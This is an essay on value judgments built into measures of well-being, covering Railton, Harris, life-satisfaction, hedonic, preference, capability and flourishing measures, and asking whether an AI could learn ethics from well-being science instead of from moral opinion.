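# Value Judgments in the Measurement of Well-Being and What an AI Could Learn from Them

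## Why look to well-being science for an alternative to moral opinion?

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers now measure it under names such as happiness, quality of life, life satisfaction and welfare. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2017) groups their work as the science of well-being. The ambition behind it is old. In 1798, the French statesman Jean-Jacques-Régis Cambacérès identified social science with the means of securing happiness for everyone. Today the field has its own societies, journals and institutes. When Alexandrova wrote, a search for "well-being" in PubMed, a database of medical research, returned over five million entries, twice as many as "cancer".

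One proposal for teaching ethics to an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to have it learn from research on what makes lives go well, rather than from people's beliefs about right and wrong. The proposal appeals mainly to people who doubt that moral opinion is good enough to copy.

### The trouble with copying opinions

AI systems learn moral views from people in several ways. Language models learn to predict human writing, which is full of moral judgments. Developers then usually adjust the models using ratings from human judges or principles the developers wrote themselves. Some researchers have also trained models directly on large collections of moral verdicts about everyday situations. In each case, the system learns what some group of people thinks is right, including the group's mistakes.

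If errors in moral judgment fell at random, a developer could cancel many of them by averaging over many people, but there is reason to doubt that they do. The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that where large conflicts of interest go together with large differences in power, the dominant moral views are unlikely to give everyone's interests equal weight. One of his examples of an arrangement that excluded people's interests is New World plantation slavery, which emerged late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. A system that learned its ethics from respectable opinion in a slaveholding society would probably have learned to defend slavery, and more data of the same kind would only have made it more confident. Opinion today may be much better, but surveying it is a poor way to find out how much better.

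### Moral facts as natural facts

This alternative to moral opinion depends on naturalist moral realism. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. Naturalists add that these are natural facts, which on the usual reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), means facts of the kind that scientific methods uncover. Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts but think they are a distinct kind that empirical science cannot discover, while error theorists and expressivists reject moral facts of either kind. Still, the same entry describes naturalism as one of the most popular positions on the nature of ethics, perhaps the most popular, though it adds that philosophers agree very little on what "natural" means.

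If the naturalists are right, a learner needs to know which natural facts to study. The stock example in the literature is the claim that goodness is pleasure, which some naturalists would understand on the model of "water is H2O". Chemists had to discover what water is; nobody could have worked it out by reflecting on the word. If goodness were likewise identical to something psychologists can study, a system could learn about goodness by studying that thing. But some naturalists warn that goodness could be a natural property with no name other than "goodness", in which case a learner could not simply look it up under a scientific term.

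Facts about what benefits people are the leading alternative to moral opinion. Every plausible ethical view gives some weight to well-being, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out, and a large science of it already exists. Railton's theory is the most useful to follow in detail here because he builds morality up from an account of what is good for a single person, treats moral inquiry as continuous with empirical inquiry, and thinks that current moralities could be wrong "in quite general ways".

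### Railton on what is good for a person

Railton begins with what a person actually wants. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion and regret it later, so their wants alone are not an adequate account of their good. He therefore imagines an idealised counterpart of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in working out how to reach his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. Asking what A+ wants for himself would be a mistake because, for example, A+ already knows everything and has no use for further information, while A may need it badly.

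Railton's illustration is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon make him better and would even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus can see all this, and so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton calls this an objective interest of Lonnie's and defines a person's good in terms of it:

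*X is good for A if and only if X would satisfy an objective interest of A.*

Lonnie has this interest because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available to him. Lonnie-Plus's verdict follows from those facts and does not create them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where an ideally informed observer would assign an event a certain probability because the laws of physics give it that probability. This makes the account attractive to someone who wants to get away from opinion, since on Railton's view not even a perfect opinion makes something good for a person.

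Railton argues that these facts leave traces a learner could use. In his story Lonnie drinks the milk, feels much worse, and later happens to buy a lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better by the next morning. After enough trips like this he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, possibly without ever learning why. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism, through which people tend to keep the wants whose satisfaction turns out well for them. He draws qualified predictions from it, including that individuals will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and that people will agree most about what is desirable in the areas of life where they are most alike and where trial and error works well.

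Railton admits that the mechanism is loose. A person's wants may at any time differ from his interests by any amount, and cultures can teach people to want things that are bad for them. He thinks it is not rare for someone to live out a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests. A researcher also cannot produce an A+ and interview him, because giving a person all that knowledge would probably change the psychology the researcher hoped to learn about. So even on an account that makes a person's good a matter of fact, the evidence about that good is indirect.

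Loeb (1995) describes "full-information" theories like Railton's as enormously popular, and Rosati (1995) places Railton's in a line of "Ideal Advisor" accounts that runs from Henry Sidgwick through John Rawls and Richard Brandt.

### Harris's popular version

Far more people have met the idea through *The Moral Landscape* (2010), by the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris. He claims that questions about values are really questions about the well-being of conscious creatures. He argues that because human well-being depends entirely on events in the world and states of the brain, there must be scientific truths about it, and therefore about how people ought to live. He pictures a landscape in which the peaks are the greatest possible flourishing and the valleys the deepest suffering. There may be many peaks, and he compares this to food, since nobody thinks there is one right thing to eat,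 yet the difference between food and poison is a matter of fact.

Harris separates questions that nobody can answer in practice from questions that have no answer. Nobody can find out how many mosquito bites occurred in the last minute, but there was some number. He treats the physical punishment of schoolchildren, which was still legal in twenty-one US states when he wrote, as a question that also has an answer, and one that is easier to find. He reports that, according to the research, it leads to more violence. He also argues that in any field of knowledge some opinions do not count, and he sees no reason why human well-being should be different.

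That attitude is close to the proposal for AI. In a later restatement, *Facts & Values*, Harris (2024) distinguishes describing what people do in the name of morality from finding out how good human life could be. A system that learns from people's moral statements is doing something like the first, and the proposal would move it to the second.

Harris asks readers to grant only that some people have better lives than others, and that these differences depend in a lawful way on the brain and the world. He contrasts a widow fleeing killers in a civil war with a rich, healthy and happily married philanthropist. Nearly everyone will agree that the philanthropist has the better life. But the philanthropist is better off in every respect, so the example doesn't help us compare lives that are each better in some ways, such as a calm life with few achievements and an anxious one with many. Ranking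 those requires saying what well-being consists of, and Harris leaves that open. He compares well-being to health, which is also hard to define exactly and whose meaning may change as science advances.

Critics attacked this gap. Brian Earp, writing on an Oxford University ethics blog, objected that the argument's starting point, that morality is all about the well-being of conscious creatures, is a philosophical premise, not a scientific finding. *The Moral Landscape*, a Discover magazine piece that shares the book's title, raises the objection that there is no unit of well-being to look for in the brain. Harris replies that there is no unit of sadness or boredom either, and psychologists study both. This seems a fair answer to the demand for a physical unit, but it does not settle which mental states, or which other features of a life, make up well-being.

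### What is good for someone and what is right

Well-being also differs from morality. Philosophers distinguish what is good for a person, or prudential value, from what is morally good or right, or moral value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The donation may be morally good and may benefit the people it helps. It may or may not be good for the donor, but even if it is, "good for the donor" and "morally good" mean different things.

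Well-being and morality can also conflict. Railton admits that some people may be made in such a way that repulsive things are in their objective interest, and he prefers to call such things morally bad rather than deny that they could benefit anyone. Rosati, discussing ideal advisors, similarly cautions that not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good. Such a person might want herself to make a sacrifice for strangers.

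Railton therefore needs an additional step to reach morality, and he says he has no right to speak of moral realism until he takes it. He identifies what is morally right with what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally, under full and vivid information. On this account, a society might be unjust even though every member believes it to be just. If its arrangements discount some group's interests, Railton expects signs such as alienation, loss of morale and weakening authority to appear well before anyone's beliefs about justice change. A learner who watched for those signs could in principle detect a wrong that no opinion survey would pick up. But the equal counting of interests is a substantive moral theory, as Railton says, and he calls it "hardly uncontroversial". Harris directly defines "good" as whatever supports well-being, though he acknowledges a tension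 between what is good for an individual and what is good for society.

Well-being science bears directly only on prudential value. An AI could predict exactly what would benefit each of six people and still be unable to determine whether it may deceive one of them to help the other five.

### Theories of well-being

Harris left open the question of what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort their answers into three families, a division the Happier Lives Institute credits to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Social scientists often favour a fourth view.

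Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, which seems to imply that a long enough life as a barely sentient oyster, with very faint pleasure, would be better than eighty fulfilling years as a human. Some hedonists accept this, while John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by ranking some kinds of pleasure above others.

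Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Cases like Lonnie's glass of milk are a standard problem for the simple version. Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the most influential versions look instead to what people would want if they were better informed. Railton's account is usually counted among these.

Objective-list theories hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment is an example from well-being science. Critics doubt that friends would improve the life of someone who does not care about friendship.

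Life-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it judges that, overall, it is going well. According to the working paper *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, this view is popular with social scientists and the wider public, but philosophers barely discuss it. The paper argues that the view amounts to a type of desire theory, one about what people want for their lives as a whole.

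These theories can disagree about the same person. Suppose a woman gave up a career she badly wanted and still wants it, but is cheerful on most days. A hedonist will think she is doing well, while a desire theorist will see a serious loss. An objective-list theorist will want to know what else her life contains, and a life-satisfaction theorist will ask how satisfied she is with her life.

### The difficulty

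Researchers who measure well-being face the same choice. Alexandrova describes their dispute over how to assess a nation's well-being. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Layard have argued for the balance of positive over negative emotion, development economists tend to prefer consumption and access to resources, and Ed Diener and his colleagues favour life satisfaction. Alexandrova thinks the disagreement is partly about values, and that any standard of measurement already assumes some view of what is valuable.

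This suggests an argument against the whole proposal:

1. To learn what promotes well-being, a system needs a measure of well-being.
2. To choose a measure, someone has to take a view of what is good for people.
3. A view of what is good for people is an evaluative opinion.
4. So a system that learns ethics from the science of well-being has not escaped opinion.

The opinion in question is about prudential value, and a researcher could hold it without having any settled moral views. "Opinion" here includes careful judgments, so the argument is not an accusation of bias or sloppy work. It applies equally to a measure whose designers thought hard about the good life and defended their choice in print.

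## What does each measure assume is good for a person?

The previous section's closing argument depends on its second step, that nobody can choose a measure of well-being without taking a view of what is good for people. One way to check this is to look at how researchers compute the scores. Nearly all measures in use track life satisfaction, hedonic balance, preference satisfaction, capability, or some list of goods. For each, it is fairly easy to describe a person whose score seems wrong, and arguing about that case tends to reveal the value judgment behind the measure.

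### Life satisfaction

Psychologists usually measure life satisfaction with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate how far they agree with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the University of Connecticut's copy, the first is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and the last is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The other three are about whether the conditions of their life are excellent, whether they are satisfied with their life, and whether they have so far got the important things they want.

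Researchers add the five answers for a total between 5 and 35, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the statements scores 20, which the scoring key labels neutral. Scores of 31 and above count as extremely satisfied, and scores of 9 and below as extremely dissatisfied.

The scale is appealing because respondents judge their lives by their own ideals. A nun and a stockbroker can both score 35 without the researchers having to decide which of them lives better. But the researchers have already decided that a person's own verdict is what counts, rather than, for example, how she feels from hour to hour or whether she has friends. The wording adds further assumptions. A nun who is entirely satisfied may still disagree that the conditions of her life are excellent if she takes "conditions" to mean food and heating. A man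 who is happy in his second marriage may want to change a great deal about his first if he could live his life over. Both lose points for reasons that have little to do with how satisfied they are.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova mentions a "kvetch" whom this approach would misjudge, someone who complains constantly but is in fact doing well. She gives him only half a sentence, so the details here are invented. Suppose he has good friends, good health and work he enjoys, and grumbles about all of it. If he privately thinks his life is going well and complains out of habit, his low score is a measurement error that a patient interviewer could correct. But if he sincerely judges his life a disappointment while enjoying most of it, his score accurately reflects his satisfaction, and a better questionnaire would give the same result. Whether he is badly off then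 depends on whether well-being consists in satisfaction. Alexandrova argues that psychologists who use these questionnaires cannot discover a complainer who is doing well, because their definition of well-being already excludes him.

### The Cantril ladder

International surveys more often rely on a single question, the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is "the worst possible life for you", and say which step they are on. The polling company Gallup has collected more than 2.5 million answers since 2005, and the *World Happiness Report* uses them to rank countries. The ladder seems even more neutral than Diener's scale, because it doesn't list things to be satisfied with and the words "for you" let each respondent decide what the best life is.

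Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested whether the wording is as neutral as it looks. They gave 1,581 adults in the UK one of five versions of the question. One was the original, one left out the ladder, and one left out both the ladder and the words "bottom" and "top". The last two also replaced the best possible life with the happiest life or the most harmonious life. After answering, participants wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale brought to mind and said which level they would like to be at.

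Of the words people used to describe the top of the original ladder, 17.3% were in standard dictionaries of words about power and money. The share fell by 6 percentage points without the ladder, and by a little over 10 without "bottom" and "top". People still mentioned money when the ladder was removed, but they wrote less about being rich and more about security, comfort, health, relationships and family. The harmony version produced the largest change, with less than a third as many power and money words as the original. Scores on the original ladder also tracked people's sense of their social rank more closely than scores on any other version.

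The effect is real but limited. Most of the words about the top of the ladder had nothing to do with power or money, and a statistical model predicting from the descriptions whether a person had seen the ladder did only somewhat better than chance. All the participants were in the UK. The researchers ran the original and no-ladder versions in one data collection and the other three a month later, so only the comparison between those first two has the full protection of random assignment. That comparison still shows that an image that looks like a mere answering aid can change which features of life people weigh.

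The answers about preferred levels may be a bigger problem for users of the ladder, because analysts generally assume that a higher step is better and that everyone would like to reach 10. People who saw the original ladder preferred on average to be at 8.4, and fewer than a third chose the top, even though the question defines the top as the best possible life *for them*. The average rose to 8.9 without the ladder image, but 10 was not the majority choice in any of the five versions. Nilsson and colleagues have no explanation for this. People may hear "best possible" as a life of wealth and status that they do not particularly want. If so, a country whose average rises from 8 to 9 is not clearly moving towards what its citizens regard as good.

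### Hedonic balance

Hedonic balance is a person's pleasant feeling minus their unpleasant feeling over a period, so researchers need to know how people feel at many moments. In experience sampling, participants carry a device that prompts them during the day to record what they are doing and how they feel. In the day reconstruction method, which is less disruptive, participants divide a day into episodes, such as getting dressed, commuting and a morning meeting, and rate how they felt during each one.

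The researcher then has to combine the ratings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Steps Toward a Science of Well-Being*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues took a person's "happy" rating and subtracted the highest of their ratings for tense, depressed and angry. Suppose a woman rates an hour at work 3 for happy, 4 for tense, 0 for depressed and 1 for angry. On Kahneman's rule, the hour scores −1 and counts as unpleasant. If he had subtracted the average of the three negative ratings instead, the hour would score about +1.3 and count as pleasant. He chose the rule because he thought one bad feeling was enough to make a lousy time of day. This claim about what makes an hour bad seems plausible, but the ratings cannot confirm it.

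Kahneman also reported the U-index, the share of a person's time when this score is below zero. Every minute below zero counts the same, so an hour of mild irritation adds as much to the index as an hour of severe pain.

Behind these instruments is a theory of how momentary feelings add up. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, start with what they call instant utility, *u*(*t*), which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is at moment *t*. It is zero when the person feels neither good nor bad. The total for an episode that lasts from time 0 to time *T* is the area between the curve and the zero line, where the parts below the line count as negative:

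*U* = ∫₀ᵀ *u*(*t*) d*t*

They derive this sum from conditions that look hard to reject:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever came before or after it.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks episodes by the sum of momentary feelings over time, though the researcher may first have to rescale the feelings. If a further condition also holds, differences between levels of feeling are meaningful, and she can add the feelings without rescaling them.

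One consequence is that the order of good and bad times does not matter. A life that begins in misery and ends in joy has the same total as the reverse. Many people think the first life is better, and anyone who agrees has to give up one of the three conditions, most likely the last. Another choice is whether to use the total or the average. Kahneman's *Objective happiness* (1999) evaluates a single episode by its total but defines a person's happiness over a period as the average. This choice decides the previous section's comparison, devised by the philosopher Roger Crisp, between a human life and a very long oyster life. Eighty human years at a level of 8 add up to 640, and ten thousand oyster years at 0.1 add up to 1,000, so the oyster has the higher total but a much lower average.

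Kahneman and his colleagues had good evidence that people do not judge an experience by adding up its moments. In one experiment, participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which most of them still found unpleasant, but less so. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a repeat of the study with 37 new people, 65% did the same. People seem to remember roughly the average of the worst moment and the last moment, and to take almost no account of how long an experience lasted.

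Kahneman and colleagues treat this choice as a mistake, and it is one if the sum of momentary feelings is what matters. But the participants chose the memory they disliked less. The experiment could not settle whether the experience or the memory should count, and Kahneman and his colleagues write that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has made experienced feeling a relevant criterion. Kahneman eventually moved away from that judgment. In a 2018 interview he said it was much more important than he had once thought for people to be satisfied with their lives, as they remember them and tell the story of them.

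Alexandrova uses the tortured artist as an example of a person whom hedonic measures misjudge. The artist spends most of her days anxious, frustrated and tired, but she wholeheartedly endorses her life. She would score well on Diener's scale and badly on any measure of moment-to-moment feeling. A hedonist can coherently reply that she is sacrificing her well-being for her work, even if the sacrifice may be admirable. The artist would reject this reply, and a researcher who uses a hedonic measure has sided against her.

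The philosopher Robert Nozick described the reverse case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person. If they are right to refuse, hedonic balance cannot be the whole of well-being, since nobody would have a better balance than the person in the tank. Life satisfaction has the same problem, because she believes she has written the novel and would probably agree strongly with all five of Diener's statements.

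Nozick's experience machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first seems. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the case by asking people to suppose that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half preferred to stay. This suggests that part of people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine comes from attachment to the life they already have. Still, about half wanted to give up a life that felt fine to get a real one, which is hard to understand if people care only about feelings. A hedonist can insist that these people are wrong about their own good, but then the case for her measure depends on how well she can defend her theory of value against public opinion.

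### Preference satisfaction

Mainstream economists usually avoid questions about feelings and look at what people choose. This preference view is related to desire theory and treats choices as evidence of what a person wants. The standard tool is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. If a commuter would pay up to £40 for a seat on a faster train and the fare is £25, she gains £15. In a cost-benefit analysis of a new railway, economists add up such gains and losses for everyone the railway affects.

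This method is so familiar that some of its users do not notice that it makes any assumptions. Alexandrova reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means. But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A banker might offer £500 for a better seat at the opera, while a cleaner on a low wage can offer no more than £50 for an inhaler. A simple sum of gains then values the opera seat at ten times as much as the inhaler. Some economists correct for this by giving more weight to the gains of poorer people, while others leave the sums unweighted and treat distribution as a matter for politicians. Both approaches involve a judgment about how much a pound should count when it goes to the banker rather than the cleaner.

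Choices can also mislead us about what is good for a single person. Kahneman and his colleagues describe a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps in pain, forgets, and the next morning is indifferent between the two. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

Equivalent income is a more careful version of the preference approach, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey and others have developed. It covers things that people cannot buy, such as health, and it lets people disagree about how much those things matter. Suppose that a person has income *y* and lives in conditions *x*, for example a certain state of health. The researcher picks reference conditions *r*, for example full health, and finds the income *y*\* at which the person would be indifferent between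 the two situations:

(*y*\*, *r*) ~ (*y*, *x*)

The number *y*\* is the person's equivalent income. It depends on her own trade-offs, so an illness lowers it more for someone who cares a great deal about her health than for someone who hardly minds being ill.

The choice of reference conditions can change who counts as worse off. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both earn £30,000 and have the same moderate illness. Ana would give up £12,000 a year to be fully healthy, and Ben would give up only £3,000, so Ana counts as worse off when the reference is full health. If their health became much worse, Ana would need £45,000 a year to be as well off as she is now, and Ben would need £33,000, so Ben counts as worse off when the reference is that poorer health.

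| Reference health | Ana's equivalent income | Ben's equivalent income |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | £18,000 | £27,000 |
| The illness they both have | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| A much worse illness | £45,000 | £33,000 |

Ana is worse off than Ben by the first row, equally well off by the second and better off by the third, though nothing about either of them has changed. Supporters of the method argue for choosing full health because two healthy people with the same income seem equally well off, however much each of them values health. This is a reasonable principle of fairness for comparing people, but it isn't part of Ana's or Ben's preferences. The argument is also harder to extend to conditions that have no obvious best level, such as the number of children a person has or how religious her neighbourhood is.

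Economists must also decide which preferences count. Alexandrova notes that supporters of the preference view call the desires that carry authority "clean" preferences. Some cleaning is uncontroversial. Lonnie craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated, and the amnesiac would avoid the faulty toaster if he remembered it. It is less clear what to do about a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she did not, because discarding either desire means siding with the other.

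The cold-water experiment raises the same problem more sharply. Most people who went through both trials chose to repeat the longer one, but nearly everyone chose the shorter when Kahneman and his colleagues asked people to compare descriptions of two such trials. An economist could call the second preference clean because the comparison is explicit, or the first because it comes from experience. To decide between the two preferences, she would need some idea of what is good for these people.

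Preferences are hardest to clean when a person's circumstances have shaped them. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their deprivation hardly shows up in measures of desire or happiness. One of his examples was a 1944 survey of a district near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, though there was no reason to think the widows were healthier. Life satisfaction has the same problem, because a person who expects little may sincerely feel that her life is close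 to her ideal.

Not every preference that has adapted to circumstances should be discounted. Someone who loses the use of her legs may take up new work and new interests and come to value them as much as the old ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that talk of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who report that their lives are good. The widow and the disabled person have both adjusted what they want to what they can get, and an observer can't tell from the adjustment alone whether the result is good for them. To distinguish the two cases, the observer has to say what the widow lacks that she ought to have.

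### Capability

Sen's own solution was to measure well-being by a person's functionings and capability instead of her mental states or wants. Her functionings are what she actually is and does, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of her community. Her capability is the range of functionings that are really open to her. In Sen's standard example, a person who fasts and a person who starves are both undernourished, but only the first could eat. On the capability approach, the widow near Calcutta is badly off if she cannot get enough food or see a doctor, whatever she says about her health.

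Someone still has to say which capabilities matter. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), defended a list of ten that every government should secure for its citizens up to some threshold:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of the good and plan one's life
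- affiliation with others
- a relation to other species and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Sen declined to adopt a fixed list and argued that communities should decide through public discussion. He and Nussbaum disagree partly about who has the standing to make this value judgment, but neither thinks researchers can do without one.

The best-known statistic to come out of this tradition is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It covers three areas, each with an index that normally lies between 0 and 1. In its current form these are:

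Health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

Education = ½ × (average years of schooling of adults / 15 + expected years of schooling of children / 18)

Income = (ln *GNI* − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Here *GNI* is gross national income per person in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each doubling of income count the same. The overall index is the geometric mean of the three:

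HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

A country where life expectancy is 72 years, adults have 9 years of schooling, children can expect 14.4 years of schooling and income is $15,000 per person scores 0.80 for health, 0.70 for education and 0.76 for income, which gives it an HDI of about 0.75.

The formula puts an implicit price on a year of life. In a poor country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, an additional year of life expectancy would raise the index as much as an additional $59 of income per person. In a rich country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it would raise the index as much as about $6,500. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index for this. Some of the gap is defensible, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. But the additional year is also worth a smaller share of income in the poor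 country, about 6% against 11%, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing that on purpose. It results from multiplying the three scores and from the minimum and maximum values chosen.

The index is also a rather distant proxy for capability, or what people could do. It records how long people live and how much schooling they get, averaged over a country. These are functionings, or what people achieve. An Amish farmer who left school at fourteen and earns little, out of religious conviction, lowers his country's score as much as a neighbour who left school because his family needed the money. The index therefore does not capture Sen's distinction between fasting and starving. A measure of capability would treat the farmer more fairly, but it would still give a high score to someone who has every opportunity and is too depressed to enjoy any of them.

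### Lists of goods and flourishing scales

Psychologists who think that well-being is more than feeling good or being satisfied usually ask people about several areas of life. *Optimizing Well-Being*, by Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff, describes two research traditions. One studies subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction with the balance of positive and negative feeling. The other studies psychological well-being, which concerns how a person engages with "existential challenges of life". *From happiness to meaning*, by Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen (2026), traces the second tradition to Aristotle and includes in it Seligman's list from the previous section, known as PERMA after the initials of its five elements. The usual PERMA questionnaire has three questions for each element, answered from 0 to 10, and the element's score is the average of the three answers.

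The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard proposed another widely used measure in 2017. It has two questions, again answered from 0 to 10, for each of five areas. These are how happy and satisfied people are, how healthy they are in body and mind, whether they find meaning and purpose in their lives, their character, and their close relationships. The ten answers add up to a score out of 100. A longer version adds two questions about financial and material security, on the grounds that people need it to keep the other goods.

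Such scales assume that things like relationships and accomplishment are good for everybody, including people who do not want them. A contented hermit will lose points for relationships, and an easygoing man who never set himself a goal will lose points for accomplishment. Most people may well benefit from friends and achievements, but the hermit gets a lower score whether or not his solitude harms him.

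For the character questions in the Harvard measure, respondents rate how far they always act to promote good, even in difficult circumstances, and how far they can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. The first question appears to be about moral goodness, and counting it toward well-being assumes that moral goodness makes a person's own life go better, which is a substantive claim. Alexandrova imagines a firm Aristotelian who builds virtue into her measure of well-being and then finds that well-being is very low in a community of sociopaths. Her value judgment largely determined that finding before she collected any data. The Harvard measure would not reliably produce the same finding, because respondents rate their own character and a sociopath may rate his highly.

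Most flourishing scales also depend on self-report, so they differ from the philosophical theory they resemble. Objective-list theorists hold that friendship and achievement themselves are good for people, but the scales record whether people *feel* that they have them. The person in Nozick's experience machine would score 10 for both relationships and accomplishments, so researchers who adopt a list to get away from purely mental measures are still closer to them than they might think.

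### Choices inside every measure

Researchers who agree about what well-being is still have to make choices when they design a measure of it, and these choices affect who counts as doing well.

Researchers who design a well-being measure have to choose its items. *Construction and validation of a measure of integrative well-being in seven languages* presents the Pemberton Happiness Index, which asks about meaning, autonomy and other goods. One item states that the person's life is full of "learning experiences and challenges that make me grow". Someone who enjoys a quiet routine may disagree with it and get a lower score. Another team with the same general idea of a good life could have asked about tranquillity instead, and she would have scored higher.

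Weighting every item equally, as most scales do, is still a choice about what matters, because an area with more questions makes up more of the total. VanderWeele's shorter measure has two questions for each of five areas, so each area makes up a fifth of the total. If he had written four about relationships and left the others as they were, relationships would have made up a third. Letting respondents set their own weights avoids this, but those weights can reflect preferences that adapted to deprivation.

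The neutral point is easy to overlook because it makes no difference when researchers only compare people. It matters when they ask whether a longer life is better. Suppose a treatment would give a man ten more years at 3 out of 10 on a life-satisfaction question. If 5 is neutral, each year counts as −2 and the treatment does him 20 points of harm. If 0 is neutral, the same ten years are a benefit of 30 points. On the hedonic scale, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is at least a recognisable feeling that can serve as zero. Life-satisfaction scales have no equivalent, and the score of 20 that counts as neutral on Diener's scale is just the sum of five middle answers.

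The measures also differ in time frame. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale*, Diener's scale has no time frame or reference period. Respondents must decide whether they are judging this year or their whole life, and the statements suggest both, since one is about the present conditions of their life and another is about living it over again. The day reconstruction method covers a single day. A woman in the first month with a new baby might score low on that method and very high on Diener's scale, and neither result is obviously wrong.

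These decisions do not make the instruments unreliable. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, a review chapter, concludes that such measures generally have quite good psychometric properties, meaning mainly that people answer consistently and that their answers relate to other things as expected. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found a reliability of 0.83 for Diener's scale, where 1 would mean perfect consistency among the five answers. This consistency is evidence that the five statements pick out something stable about a person, but not that this is what makes her life go well. Even a perfectly reliable measure of life satisfaction would give the complainer a low score.

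Researchers don't always think about what is good for a person when they choose a measure. Alexandrova observes that they often choose measures because they are easy to use or statistically well behaved, or because their discipline has always used them. This slightly weakens the second step of the argument, since a researcher can pick a measure without holding any opinion about the good life. But the measure still implies one, which the researchers can't defend if none of them has thought about it. At least some researchers have changed their minds after looking at the question directly. A collaborator of Diener's writes on the blog Replication Index that their joint book treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure of well-being, but that he now thinks hedonic measures and life satisfaction reflect different conceptions of well-being, none of which is definitive.

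## Do the measures agree closely enough that the choice does not matter?

A researcher can admit that no measure of well-being is definitive and still doubt that the choice of measure matters much. People who are satisfied with their lives usually feel good on most days, and they are more likely to have friends, money and good health. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova says scientists sometimes tell her that happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing correlate well enough that a researcher can use whichever is most convenient and leave the philosophy out. If they are right, the argument against learning ethics from well-being science is much weaker, because every view of what is good for people would lead to roughly the same findings.

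Whether the correlations are good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the scores. Suppose researchers score a large group of people on two measures, the scores on both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is *r*. If we pick two people at random, the probability that the two measures rank them in opposite orders is

½ − arcsin(*r*) / π

If two measures have a correlation of 0.9 and their scores are jointly normal, they disagree about which of two randomly chosen people is better off about 14% of the time. At 0.5, which psychologists usually call a strong correlation, they disagree a third of the time, and at 0.25 about 42%, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. Disagreeing a third of the time may be harmless when comparing the averages of large groups, but it is a serious problem when deciding which of two people needs help more.

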